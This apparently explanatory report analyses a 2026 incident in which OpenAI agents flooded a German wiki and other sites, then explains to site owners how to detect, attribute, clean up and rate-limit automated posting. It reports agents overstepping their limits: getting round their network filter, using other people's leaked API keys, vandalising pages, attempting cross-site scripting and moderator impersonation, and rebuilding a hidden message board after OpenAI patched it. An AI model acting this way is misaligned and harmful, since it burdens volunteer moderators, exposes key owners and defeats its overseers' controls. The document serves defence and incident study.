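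Wikimedia says the agents' traffic may have contributed to the outage. Its engineers blamed "aggressive web scrapers" in their report and did not name OpenAI. They had based their first limits on a sample of one request in 128, which missed one of the scrapers. Someone found that scraper on the last day by reading the logs by hand. Wikimedia has not said whether it belonged to OpenAI.

The service was also in poor condition before the agents arrived. It depends on database software that its makers abandoned in 2018, and scrapers had taken it completely offline in January. The dates are consistent with a role for OpenAI's agents, which were already uploading to RubyGems on May 5, but the published evidence doesn't show how much they contributed.

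### Hacking, spam or something else

People who examined the agents' activity disagree about whether it was hacking. In the first Reuters story, on September 4, Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, considered the agents' efforts to tamper with DseWiki a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this after analysing the material, but Seetharaman and Satter do not give the company's reasons.

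On September 9, Reuters judged that the messages on the additional sites fell short of hacking and were in some ways "closer to spam". The researchers partly agreed, telling Nolan that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database" and had only got around restrictions on bots. But Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, said the same day that the new findings showed the agents were "even more persistent and clever" at colluding than the group had realised.

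Slade Byrd's comment is about how the agents behaved, while "hacking" and "spam" describe what they did to a site. Leaving a note on an open wiki is not hacking, however persistent the agent is, but a site's openness doesn't excuse everything an agent does there. By "collude", the wiki researchers mean that agents worked together to do better on a task, by means that the company training them never wanted. By this definition, two agents can collude without harming a website.

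The agents' acts are easier to judge separately. Posting an answer on a page that accepts edits from strangers resembles spam, at least for the person who has to delete it, although spammers want people to read their posts and the agents were writing for other agents. Replacing the front page of a wiki is vandalism. On DseWiki the agents also shared ideas for impersonating moderators and for cross-site scripting, which means planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Olejnik's description fits the attempts at cross-site scripting much better than it fits the lists of wages.

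Reuters published its comparison to spam two days before Kitts and colleagues published their findings on RubyGems. "Closer to spam" fairly describes most of the messages, but trying to steal users' keys through a server flaw is attempted hacking in the ordinary sense, whether or not it succeeded. An owner reporting an incident would do better to list the acts than to choose one word for them.

OpenAI prefers the term "misalignment", which the industry uses for behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. It also said on September 9 that it had found no other activity "matching the severity or scale" of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that summer. Even if this is true, it is little help to a site owner, because a far less serious incident can still take up weeks of a volunteer's evenings.

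### What the public posts leave open

OpenAI holds the reasoning that the wiki and RubyGems agents produced before acting. Kitts and colleagues say that without it they can't know why the agents chose their strategy.

The posts don't show whether the agents recognised the restriction on writing as a rule and decided to break it, or treated it as a technical fault, like a broken link, and looked for another way to finish the task. Either could have led to the same message on DseWiki. The right fix depends on which happened. An agent that knowingly breaks rules calls for changes in training, whereas a clearer instruction might be enough for one that never recognised the rule.

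The comment about a "malicious crawler" is weak evidence, even though it looks like an admission, because a model that has learned from security writing may use that phrase for any program that collects data in an irregular way. The agent's reasoning before the comment might show whether it had considered the harm to RubyGems or was only labelling its code.

Even a full record of the reasoning would not answer every question. Investigators would need activity logs from the agents or the registry to find out whether anyone's RubyGems keys leaked. Someone would also have to match the requests from the scraper that Wikimedia's sample missed against OpenAI's network logs to find out whether OpenAI ran it.

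## Detecting automated posting and tracing it to an operator

A site owner has the posts, the account names and the web server's logs to work from, but not the agent's reasoning or its operator's records. This evidence often shows that a program is posting, but less often shows who ran it. The investigation goes best in this order: noticing a change in posting, saving the logs, grouping the accounts, testing for automation, and then trying to identify the operator.

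### Noticing the change

The simplest signal is activity that is unusual for the site. DseWiki was so quiet that its owner could have received an email for every edit and been bothered no more than a few times a year. A busy forum needs a threshold instead, such as five times the usual number of posts for that hour of the week. Thresholds for single pages help too. The surge of visits to Vanderbilt's old link would have stood out in that link's own traffic, but perhaps not in the university's total.

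Alerts based on posting volume miss slow posting. Over about three months, the agents made fewer edits to the Massachusetts chemistry wiki than an active class might make in an afternoon. On a site like that, an alert for any edit after a long gap in activity is more useful.

Ready-made detection rules can also miss the activity they are meant to catch. In response to the DseWiki story, the security firm Security Arsenal published a sample rule for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. It flags edits submitted as forms by a program that doesn't identify itself as a browser. But DseWiki runs on different software, and its agents could save edits with requests normally used to fetch pages, so the rule would probably have missed those edits. A safer rule counts saved changes, whatever kind of request produced them.

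Someone still has to recognise what an alert means. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that DseWiki's moderator mistook the agents' links for spam, and the activity went undetected until late August. Spam usually advertises something, so posts that sell nothing, link to official statistics and address other posters deserve a closer look.

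### Saving the logs

Before deleting anything, the owner should copy the posts, with their exact times and account names, and the server's access log. For each request, this log normally lists the time, the sender's network address, the page requested and the name the visiting program sends. Many servers overwrite their logs after a few weeks, so if someone else hosts the site, as Leitner does for DseWiki, the owner should ask for the logs the same day. The owner should keep the copy on a separate machine and note the time zone. European owners should also decide how long to keep it, because network addresses can count as personal data.

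Von Arx and colleagues used the wiki's edit history to rebuild and study pages that the moderator had already deleted, SiliconANGLE reports. Many forums keep no such history, but the access log can sometimes fill the gap because it usually contains the full web address of each request. If an edit was sent as a page-fetching request, its text may therefore remain in the log after the post is deleted. For an ordinary form submission, the log usually shows only that someone sent something.

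Agents may also destroy evidence. The security firm Asymmetric Security found signs that OpenAI's agents had used unconventional methods to erase records, according to Smalley.

### Grouping the accounts

Grouping means finding accounts that probably belong together before deciding whether any of them is an agent. The best evidence is a string of text that two unrelated people would be unlikely to share. If fifty accounts link to the same 200-character database query, with the same spelling mistake, they are almost certainly connected. A shared link to the US Census Bureau's home page is weak evidence, because fifty unrelated people may all link to it.

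Cornelißen, drawing on DeGraff's analysis, describes 495 queries that the agents sent to the FBI's crime statistics. Most used a free demonstration key that the US government offers to everybody, so two accounts whose posts contain it could easily be unrelated. Four used a student's key, which the student had accidentally published in 2023 in a file too large for GitHub to index for search. Two accounts that both use this rarer key are much more likely to have a common source.

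Shared text is not reliable evidence of a common operator when people have other reasons to copy. Members of a forum quote one another, and a school class may post thirty versions of the same homework question. An agent can also reword a message each time, which defeats exact matching. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) tried to address rewording by grouping accounts by the meaning of their text. (Sock puppets are accounts that one person runs while pretending to be different people.) The study recommends connecting automated analysis to Wikipedia's human investigators. This seems right because different people who care about the same subject also write texts with similar meanings.

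Similar usernames, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", can also suggest that accounts are related, and searching for a shared prefix will find more of them. But a poster can choose any name, so names alone can't show that accounts belong together.

A network address can link accounts with unrelated names, but it is easy to misread. A mobile phone company may put thousands of customers behind one address, and a cloud provider may rent the same address to different customers from one week to the next. Posters can also send their traffic through a relay or through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Agents on DseWiki discussed using Tor, according to eSecurity Planet.

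### Testing for automation

Posting speed is good evidence of automation if the owner measures it for each account. An account that posts 40 long messages in a minute is a program, but 40 accounts that post one message each may be people responding to a thunderstorm. Posting hours are useful evidence over a longer period. People have to sleep, so an account that posts evenly through day and night for a week probably isn't run by a person. A program can avoid the first signal by waiting between posts and the second by running only in office hours. Both signals also flag harmless scripts, and Security Arsenal warns that a company wiki with automatic documentation updates will need exceptions.

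The label a program sends to identify itself is useful when it is accurate. The Wikimedia Foundation's July 2025 slides, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, list having traffic arrive with its origin documented as one of the foundation's aims. However, any program can send the label of an ordinary browser, and an agent that controls a real browser does so without trying to deceive anyone. Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake, but an operator who wants to stay hidden won't use them.

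If a site owner suspects that a program is posting, they can rename the text box in the posting form. This stops a simple script but not an agent or a person. Speed helps distinguish agents from people. If twelve accounts adjust within seconds of a change made at four in the morning, they are probably agents.

Text classifiers estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, but their error rates depend heavily on whose writing they judge. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays from an English test for foreign learners, and on average they wrongly labelled about 61% of the essays as AI-written. Experienced readers can do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority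 vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 articles. But the articles were much longer than a typical forum post, and models have changed a good deal since.

Even a perfect classifier of machine-written text would not show whether an agent had posted it, because people also use language models, for example to translate their own posts. Many of the agents' posts on DseWiki were also links, or answers like "20,369", which contain no prose to classify.

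A forum owner can measure a classifier's false-alarm rate using the forum's own old posts. Posts from before 2020 almost certainly came from people or simple scripts, so the owner can pick a thousand that look human and run the classifier on them. If it flags 20, its false-alarm rate on that forum's older writing is about 2%. Measuring how many agents the classifier misses is harder.

### What a flag is worth

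Even with a 2% false-alarm rate, a detector can flag more people than agents. Suppose the surveyor's weather forum has 10,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to agents, and a detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. It would flag 95 agents and 198 of the 9,900 people. If the surveyor banned all 293 flagged accounts, about two-thirds of the banned accounts would belong to people.

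This happens because people outnumber agents on the forum by 99 to 1. On DseWiki in June 2026, hardly anyone but agents was posting, so nearly every new name was an agent's and even a crude detector would usually have been right. A site owner therefore needs a rough idea of how common agents are on the site before deciding what to do with a flag.

Grouping accounts can greatly improve the result. Suppose the surveyor first sorts the accounts into 2,000 groups of five, using rare links they share, and 20 of the groups turn out to be all agents and the other 1,980 all people. The surveyor runs the same detector but acts only if it flags at least three accounts in a group.

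If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least three people out of five is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 1 in 13,000. Across 1,980 groups, that gives an average of 0.15 wrongly flagged groups, or less than one person. A group of five agents has a 99.9% chance of reaching the threshold, so the surveyor also catches nearly all of the agents.

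A detector's mistakes are often not independent, though. Five English learners in one class may all write in a style that a text classifier mistakes for a model's. In the worst case, the detector is right or wrong about a whole group at once, and grouping doesn't help.

| Method | Agents flagged | People flagged | Agents as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each account alone | 95 | 198 | 32% |
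| Judge groups of five; mistakes independent | About 100 | About 1 | About 99% |
| Judge groups of five; mistakes shared by the whole group | 95 | 198 | 32% |

Real forums will fall somewhere between the last two rows. To get closer to the better one, the surveyor should group accounts by one kind of evidence and test them with another. Grouping by shared links and testing by posting times is better than grouping by similar wording and testing with a text classifier, because similar wording can make the classifier repeat the same mistake five times. A real group may also include a curious member who copied an agent's link, so someone should look at each account before banning it.

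### How outsiders found the 2026 activity

Von Arx and colleagues uncovered the agents without access to the affected sites' alerts. They began by asking Kimi K3 which kinds of software accept edits through requests normally used to fetch pages, then used a script to question the model further about each kind, as Willison recounts.

This method doesn't require a sample of the agents' writing, so it can find a group that nobody has seen before. But it finds only the places that the searcher or the model thinks of. A list of old forum software would not have led anyone to Vanderbilt's statistics page, which became a message channel because it displayed, unchecked, the address a visitor claimed to come from.

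After the researchers published the DseWiki posts, other people could search for copies. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases. According to Axios, he was sharing new sites within a few hours of the report's release. Satter and Seetharaman report that other investigators looked for strings that also appeared on the German wiki around the same time, similar usernames, and the same obscure questions, such as those about cancer in Iowa.

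These matches differ in strength. A question about cancer in Iowa is weak evidence because a student or a health official could have asked it. A username is better evidence if it is long and strange. Exact strings are the strongest evidence, especially in large numbers. Cornelißen reports that DeGraff found 391 addresses from Vanderbilt's log word for word in the agents' wiki posts. This is hard to explain without a connection between the two sites, although someone could in principle have copied the addresses from one to the other.

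Most of the volunteers' finds were much smaller, often a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. Searching for known phrases also tends to find more posts from the same group of agents, and would miss another company's agents with different tasks and habits. The long list of sites connected to OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that other companies' agents behaved better.

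Willison turned the same data into a database that anyone can search. Site owners can look in it for their own site's address, or check whether strange posts on their site contain strings from DseWiki.

### Asking who ran the agents

Matching strings can show that one group of agents wrote on two sites, but not who started the group. For DseWiki, OpenAI was the obvious candidate. The main alternative was an outside customer running OpenAI's models, as Ines runs Brightwell's. In that case, OpenAI would have been the developer but not the agent operator. Most of the public evidence fits both explanations to some degree.

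About half the accounts had names that alluded to OpenAI, Nolan reports. This suggests the agents ran on an OpenAI model, since models often learn their maker's name in training, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI or a customer ran them. Models from other companies have also sometimes called themselves ChatGPT, and a prankster could have chosen a name like "OpenAIResearcher". More than a thousand accounts had such names, but the names aren't independent evidence, because the agents were probably copies of the same model and they could read one another's posts.

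According to eSecurity Planet, 98.5% of the suspected DseWiki edits came from addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents out computers. Such a high share is good evidence that the edits are related. That evidence would be weaker if the researchers had used the addresses to decide which edits were suspicious, but the wiki had so few other visitors that this can't have made much difference. The addresses are only modest evidence of who ran the agents, because OpenAI sometimes uses Azure but so do many other companies, including some that run OpenAI's models there.

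The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service that opens web pages for people using ChatGPT. This traffic comes from OpenAI's computers even when an outside user requested the page. An OpenAI address in a log can therefore identify the company that fetched a page but not the user who requested it. Ines's agent, by contrast, sends its questions to Brightwell's model but visits the forum from her home connection, so Brightwell never appears in the surveyor's log.

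Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* reports that the researchers found repeated visits by OpenAI employees in public server logs, although a log shows only an address, not who used it. The timing is stronger evidence, since posting stopped on June 22, the day after the first visit from an OpenAI address. The agents had been posting for about four weeks, so it is unlikely that they stopped just then for an unrelated reason.

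That makes it likely that OpenAI could stop the agents, but a developer can also stop a customer's agents by cutting off access to the model. OpenAI's staff might have looked at the wiki while investigating a customer and then closed the account, which would have left the same traces. The brief return of agents in July doesn't show who ran them either, since OpenAI might have missed one of its own runs or one of the customer's accounts.

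The content of the posts is better evidence against the customer explanation. One agent shared a detailed trick for getting around the filter on its internet connection. The filter apparently allowed only page-fetching requests, except to a short list of approved addresses, and the trick was to disguise a blocked site as one of these. Willison took this to be OpenAI's own filter. The filter and the timed questions that came back for later groups of agents look like parts of a training or testing system. An ordinary customer would have little reason to build such a system and then ask thousands of agents for the same wage figures. A company whose business is testing agents might, so there was still a small possibility that a customer was responsible.

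The researchers were open about this, and Ars Technica reports that naming OpenAI was partly an educated guess. Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that the agents were connected to the company. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, which is much stronger evidence than names or rented addresses because the admission embarrasses the company. It called the episode the "wiki incident" and classed it as misalignment, and the European Commission said it had received an incident report from the company about the wiki.

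In an earlier letter, an August 31 reply to Congress about the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, according to DeGraff's chronology. The footnote doesn't name the wiki. If it refers to the wiki agents, OpenAI was running them itself and there was no outside customer.

This confirmation doesn't extend to every site with similar posts. For example, OpenAI has not confirmed the Wikimedia Foundation's attribution (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). A spokesperson said only that OpenAI appreciated the detailed findings and was analysing the activity with the foundation. The research lab Transluce found agents misusing other government websites and described some of this activity as "not clearly attributable to OpenAI" (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government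 websites*). Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller incidents of their own, so an owner who finds strange posts from 2026 shouldn't assume that OpenAI's agents wrote them.

Tracing automated posts to an operator is slow even for a company with its own records. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it is reviewing 50 petabytes of its records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A site owner can help the company search by sending it exact times, network addresses and a few distinctive strings.

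Small operators of agents sometimes leave a public trail. When an agent called TomWikiAssist got into a dispute on Wikipedia, a kill switch worked on it the first time but not the second. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor searched the public history of the agent's code on GitHub and found evidence that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Such a record can link a person to an agent's behaviour more directly than a network address can.

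If there is no public code or admission, the cloud provider may be the only outsider that knows who ran the agents. Microsoft, for example, can look up which customer was using an Azure IP address at a given minute. But providers usually forward abuse complaints to the customer and don't reveal the customer's name without a legal order. A site owner may need much less evidence to block an address than a court would need to hold someone liable, and can block it while the complaint is still open.

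## Removing a flood of posts and limiting new ones

A site owner can stop a flood of posts without knowing who sent it. The safest order is to copy the evidence, make the site read-only, undo the unwanted edits in bulk, fix whatever let the programs post, and reopen with limits on newcomers. DseWiki's moderator instead deleted pages one at a time while the agents kept adding more.

### Why deleting page by page failed

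The moderator worked on the wiki every evening for six weeks, a total of tens of hours, according to Business Today (2026). At the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, so the backlog grew by about 300 pages a day. The peak lasted five days at most, but the clean-up took another five weeks after the edits stopped on June 22.

One person deleting 100 pages a day would need 46 days to remove all 4,584 pages that the agents created. Even at twice that rate, the backlog would have grown by 200 pages a day during the peak. An agent can create a page with a single request, while a person has to open the page, see what it is and confirm the deletion. The owner needs a way to delete pages that takes about as long for 4,000 as for 40.

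Slow deletion also gave the agents time to notice that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and to make backups. Deleting all the pages at once, while posting was disabled, would have left the agents with no pattern to notice and nowhere on the wiki to put a backup.

### Making the site read-only

Besides the posts and logs, the owner should copy the site's whole database, because a bulk undo can go wrong and this copy may be the only way to restore the site. The owner should then make the site read-only, so visitors can open pages but nobody can post or edit. Most forum and wiki software has a setting for this.

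On an old wiki, the owner should test the setting by trying to save an edit in every way the software accepts. A setting that only hides the edit button, or only refuses submitted forms, would have left DseWiki open to the agents. If no setting works, the owner can remove the web server's permission to write to the page storage. This blocks all edits but may also break logins.

Nobody would have missed a day of editing on DseWiki, but a day without posts on a forum for people in debt could harm its members. The owner of such a forum could block posts only from guests and accounts created since the flood began, so that established members can keep posting.

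### Undoing edits by source and time

Wikis and many forums record when each edit arrived and which account or network address sent it. The owner can therefore select edits with a rule, such as "everything from this cloud provider since May 24", and undo them together.

On DseWiki, this rule would have removed the roughly 98.5% of the 17,000 suspected agent edits that came from Microsoft Azure, leaving the moderator about 250 to find by hand. Restoring a copy from before May 24 would have been even simpler, and because the wiki had received only about two edits a year, the copy would probably have contained everything that people had written. On a busy forum, going back six weeks would destroy thousands of genuine posts, so the owner would need to select by source as well.

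How to undo an agent's edit depends on who else has edited the page. If the agents created the page and nobody else has edited it, the owner can delete it. If they changed an older page, such as the front page, the owner should restore the last version before their first edit. If a person edited the page after the agents did, the owner needs to check it by hand, because restoring the old version would also remove that person's work.

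Before undoing anything, the owner should read a random sample of what the rule has selected. If a sample of 50 edits contains no genuine ones, up to about 6% of the selection could still be genuine (at 95% confidence), or about 1,000 of DseWiki's 17,000 edits. If a sample of 300 also contains none, this limit falls to about 1%.

Moderators will still delete some valid posts by mistake. In Microsoft's *Wiki Admin Notice*, an older post about a spam wave, the administrators admitted that their more aggressive deletions might remove valid articles buried in the spam. Deletion should therefore be reversible. On wikis hosted by Fandom, for example, the software logs every deletion and an administrator can restore any deleted page. People also need a way to report an error. computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026) recommends that, before deleting accounts, moderators publish a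 short policy on bots that invites anyone whose account is deleted by mistake to get in touch. A site owner can also publish a list of the edits it attributes to agents, so that other owners can search it for matches. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wikimedia Foundation did this with edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents.

Undoing an edit doesn't always remove its text. Many wikis keep the edited version in a public page history, where agents can still read it. If agents used the page as a coordination board or a dead drop, the owner also has to hide those versions.

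An owner who waits for a flood before looking for these tools may lose weeks. *Wiki status update* (Boltz, 2016) describes a spam-filled wiki at the openSUSE project, which makes a version of Linux, and a month spent chasing spammers and server administrators before someone installed the necessary extensions. Cleaning up 6,612 files and more than 500 pages then took only about two weeks. Boltz's team also set up filter rules to stop new spam. A volunteer who moderates a wiki on someone else's server should ask before a flood who can install software there and how quickly they respond.

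### Repairing the way in

Reopening DseWiki without a repair would leave it open to the same flood. Its software saved edits sent as GET requests, which are meant for fetching pages. Well-built software makes changes only in response to POST requests, the kind used to submit forms. Willison traces the fault to an old module for the programming language Perl, which put values from web addresses and submitted forms into one collection. The wiki read the requested action from this collection and couldn't tell which kind of request it came from. A web address that contained the new text and an instruction to save it therefore worked as an edit.

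The fault can also occur outside this old module and wikis from 2003. PHP, which runs a large share of the web's forums, still offers a similar combined collection, although programmers can use separate ones. The web framework Django had one until 2015.

The remedy is to accept changes only through POST requests and to require a one-time token with each. When a visitor opens the edit form, the server puts a long random string in it and stores a copy. It saves the edit only if the same string comes back, and then discards the string. This stops an attacker from using a link or hidden form on another site to make a member's browser save an edit without the member knowing. The software must still refuse changes sent by GET, because an agent could fetch the edit form, read the token and put it in a web address along with its text. If nobody can change the old code, the owner may be able to set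 the web server to refuse any GET request that contains an instruction to save.

This would probably have stopped most of the agents on DseWiki, since their filter was meant to let through only GET requests. But on June 20 one of them posted how to send POST requests by disguising the address, so some might have carried on. The repair also doesn't stop people, or agents that control an ordinary browser, from submitting forms.

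Other sites had openings that this repair wouldn't have closed. Vanderbilt, for example, would need to stop its statistics page from displaying the addresses that visitors claim to come from. To find similar openings, an owner can enter an unusual word in every field and search box on the site, log out, and check where it appears on public pages, including lists of recent searches and new usernames.

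### Closing DseWiki to strangers

Since September 4, people have needed a password to edit DseWiki. They can ask Leitner for one, according to the notice that Cornelißen reproduces. The last known agent edits were nine weeks earlier, so the password can't have ended the flood, but it protected the wiki on the day its address reached the news, when anybody with an agent could have tried the same thing.

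The restriction prevents few edits, since the wiki had been getting only about two a year. Its 2,640 older pages are still readable, and its regulars know whom to ask. It does lose passing visitors who would have corrected a mistake but won't write an email to do so. Such people contributed many of the 25-year-old wiki's pages, though few have come lately, and nobody can count the corrections they would have made.

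Closing was reasonable for a dormant wiki with one volunteer moderator. Repairing the software and holding edits for approval would have kept the wiki open to strangers, but someone would have had to do the programming and then review the edits. An active forum has much more to lose from requiring a password, so its owner should try the milder measures first.

### Holding first posts and new links

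An approval queue hides a newcomer's post until a moderator accepts it. After a few accepted posts, the account can publish directly. If the surveyor's weather forum receives ten posts a day from newcomers and each takes a minute to read, the surveyor spends ten minutes a day on the queue.

During a flood, agents' posts fill the queue, but the moderator can reject the whole batch by source. The agents gain nothing by continuing, because nobody can use a post that only the moderator sees. For this to work, the queue must hide posts from everyone else, including in previews and page histories. The German Wikipedia's review system serves a different purpose, which is to protect ordinary readers from bad edits. Volunteers can search for pages with unreviewed changes, as Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* explains, but anyone can read those changes in a page's history, so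 agents could still use them to pass messages.

Someone also has to read the queue. In *Wiki vandalism?*, a discussion among users of the router software OpenWrt, one contributor observed that "no-one wants to be a moderator" and proposed letting a page's original author approve changes. If the author didn't respond in time, the wiki would publish the change automatically. That suits a quiet wiki in an ordinary week, but during a flood it would publish nearly everything, so a safer default is to let unread posts expire.

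With too few reviewers, the Greenlandic Wikipedia increasingly filled with incorrect AI translations. It had an administrator who wasn't a native speaker of Greenlandic. According to Wikimedia Deutschland, the project has since shut down. The much larger German edition now lets volunteers delete unreviewed AI-written articles immediately, without the usual discussion. A small community would benefit from agreeing on such a rule beforehand, because it can't debate each page for a week when 400 arrive a day.

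Delaying links is less work than approving posts. The forum publishes a newcomer's text immediately but hides any link in it for, say, 24 hours, which gives the owner time to notice a pattern. The first agents on DseWiki mostly saved links, so a delay would have made the wiki less useful to them. The delay wouldn't have stopped later agents from posting answers such as "20,369", and an agent can write a web address in a form that the software doesn't recognise as a link.

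Agents can also get out of the queue by writing acceptable posts. A language model can easily write three sensible comments about rainfall and begin its flood with the fourth. Requiring the accepted posts to be spread over two weeks slows this down, particularly for agents whose runs last only a few hours, but an operator can still wait two weeks. Accounts that have left the queue therefore still need a limit on how fast they can post.

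### Limiting how fast each account can post

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests or posts a source may make in a given time. The token bucket is a common design. Each account starts with a full bucket of *b* tokens. (These tokens are only a count, unrelated to the random strings in edit forms.) Each post uses one token, and the software refuses a post if the bucket is empty. It adds tokens at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full again.

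In any period of length *t*, an account starts with at most *b* tokens and receives at most *rt* more. It can therefore post at most

*b* + *rt*

times. The capacity *b* determines how many posts an account can make in a burst, and *r* determines its pace in the long run.

Suppose the surveyor sets *b* to 5 and adds one token every ten minutes. A member can answer five people in quick succession, but after that can post only once every ten minutes. A day has 144 ten-minute intervals, so an account can post at most 5 + 144 = 149 times a day. A plain quota of 149 posts a day would be worse, because an account could post 149 times just before midnight and another 149 just after, while the bucket never lets through more than five posts at once.

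A limit on each account does little if accounts are free. If the agents' 3,700 names on DseWiki had each been an account with this limit, they could have posted 3,700 × 149 = 551,300 times in a day. The real flood was far smaller. Even 17,000 edits come to fewer than five per name over six weeks, so a name with an average number of edits would never have emptied its first bucket, and the limit would have slowed only the busiest names.

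A posting limit works better if it counts all of a cloud provider's addresses together, because agents can switch addresses more easily than providers. A single limit shared by all of Azure's addresses would have held 98.5% of the DseWiki flood to 149 edits a day, when the agents were making nearly 1,900 a day in their busiest week. Few people browse the web from a cloud provider's computers, but some do so through a company network or a privacy service, and they would have to share the limit with the agents. Someone running agents can also avoid the limit by paying for a residential proxy, a service that sends traffic through ordinary home connections.

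### A cap on all newcomers together

The surveyor can also make all new accounts share one bucket. If it holds 20 tokens and gains two an hour, new accounts can make at most 20 + 48 = 68 posts in a day between them. The maximum is the same for 3,700 accounts or 3 million, so one person can manage the clean-up. Unlike the limit on each account, the shared limit doesn't depend on recognising which accounts belong together.

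However, genuine newcomers draw on the same bucket. Suppose agents try to post 1,990 times a day, close to the busiest rate on DseWiki, and people who have just joined try 10 times. If the attempts arrive in random order, the forum accepts 68 out of 2,000, or 3.4%, so on average one genuine first post gets through every three days. If the agents retried immediately, even fewer newcomers' posts would get through. Anyone who wants to keep newcomers off the forum can do so by keeping the bucket empty.

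The cap can do harm even when no agents are posting. After a hailstorm, 200 people might come to the forum for the first time to report the size of the hailstones. The cap would turn away about two-thirds of them, just when the surveyor most wants to hear from strangers. Sending the excess posts to the approval queue is better than refusing them, because the surveyor can still find the hail reports the next morning. The surveyor could also keep a separate bucket for newcomers on home connections, so that a flood from a cloud provider can't use up their share.

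### Making each post cost computation

Proof of work requires the visitor's computer to solve a puzzle before it can post. The site sends a random string. The computer appends a number to the string and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. It tries one number after another until the hash starts with a required number of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the average number of tries, so *k* zeros take about 2^*k* tries. The site can check the answer by computing a single hash.

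The delay is meant to be barely noticeable to someone posting once, while someone posting thousands of times has to pay for a lot of computing. The table assumes 2.1 million tries a second on a rented processor and 100,000 in the browser of an old phone. The last column gives the processor time for 18,000 posts, about as many as the agents left on six wikis.

| Required zero bits | One post, rented processor | One post, old phone | 18,000 posts, rented processor |
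|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.03 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| 24 | 8 seconds | 3 minutes | 40 hours |
| 30 | 9 minutes | 3 hours | 107 days |

At 20 bits, the whole flood would have taken one processor two and a half hours, at a rental cost of well under a dollar. At 30 bits, it would have cost perhaps $100 or $200, which is still trivial for an AI company, but the person with the old phone would need three hours to post a comment. None of the difficulty levels in the table would stop a funded operator without first driving that person away.

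Harper's *Bulletin* describes a public message board for AI agents that requires 20 bits of proof of work from each new identity and marks new identities as on probation. Harper acknowledges that this "does not resist a funded adversary". All 3,700 names from DseWiki could have been registered there with about half an hour of computing. The computing requirement might still deter a hobbyist's misconfigured script, or a spammer who earns a tiny fraction of a cent per post.

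Many sites now use free software called Anubis, which requires proof of work, against programs that read too much. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, its author's announcement, says it blocks the most common scrapers because they can't run the JavaScript that contains the puzzle. If a scraper solves the puzzle, Anubis lets it in. So its early success came mostly from testing whether the visitor had a modern browser, and the amount of computation mattered much less.

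According to the encyclopedia article *Anubis (software)*, the Linux news site LWN warned in July 2025 that Anubis might lose that advantage, and a month later Codeberg, which hosts open-source projects, reported that scrapers had adapted. The article also says that a purpose-built program can solve the puzzles faster than the JavaScript that ordinary visitors must run. LWN decided against using Anubis partly because it shuts out readers who have turned JavaScript off.

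### Automatic checks for bots

Some sites check visitors with a commercial service that looks for signs of automation and shows a puzzle only to suspicious visitors. hCaptcha, which sells such a service, says it regularly saw attack volume fall by 70–90% in 2026. It also says that the filters many sites use instead probably miss more than 90% of requests sent through residential proxies. These figures are at best a rough guide to AI agents on a forum, because hCaptcha has a commercial interest in them and they cover many kinds of attack. Even a 90% reduction would have left 1,300 edits in DseWiki's busiest week, more than the moderator could comfortably have handled.

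The Wikimedia Foundation has been testing hCaptcha as a replacement for its older CAPTCHA puzzles. Its plan, posted on the public task tracker Wikimedia Phabricator, was to run the service almost invisibly on several wikis and measure whether fewer genuine editors completed their edits. This matters as much as the number of bots blocked, because a check that stops every agent but also a third of newcomers may do more harm than good to a wiki that depends on volunteers.

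Wikimedia also had to consider its API, which lets programs create accounts and edit pages without opening the edit form. Most new accounts now need to pass the check whether they are created through the form or the API, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Support hCaptcha for API editing interfaces* proposes extending it to all API edits from higher-risk sessions. Many forums also accept posts by email or through a mobile app, and their owners can easily overlook that a limit on the web form alone leaves those routes open.

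### What limits can't stop

All these limits reduce the number of posts, but some misuse needs only one. A controller can send a botnet its new server address in a single comment, which is well within any rate limit, and complete the proof of work on a laptop. An approval queue helps only if the moderator recognises the comment as unusual, and moderators may well approve a dull sentence with an unexplained number in it.

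Agents may also find another way to communicate. OpenAI discovered a message board inside its own systems around July 4, deleted it and patched the route its agents had used to build it. By July 8, new agents had rebuilt it using folder names as messages, according to MindStudio's *OpenAI Agents Built a Secret Message Board to Cheat a Security Test*. OpenAI's fix failed even though the company could inspect and change every part of that system. A forum owner has less control, because an agent might try any of millions of other sites.

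Sometimes the agents' next step harms someone else. The free demonstration key for the FBI's crime statistics allows 30 requests an hour. At that rate, the agents' 495 queries would have taken 16.5 hours, but some of their questions had deadlines of less than a minute.

Cornelißen reports that when the demonstration key wasn't enough, the agents used a developer's key that was visible in the FBI's public code and, in four cases, a key that a student had published by mistake. The researchers told Nolan that almost anyone could get such a key. But getting one normally means filling in a form, which the agents' filter may have prevented, and other people's keys were publicly visible.

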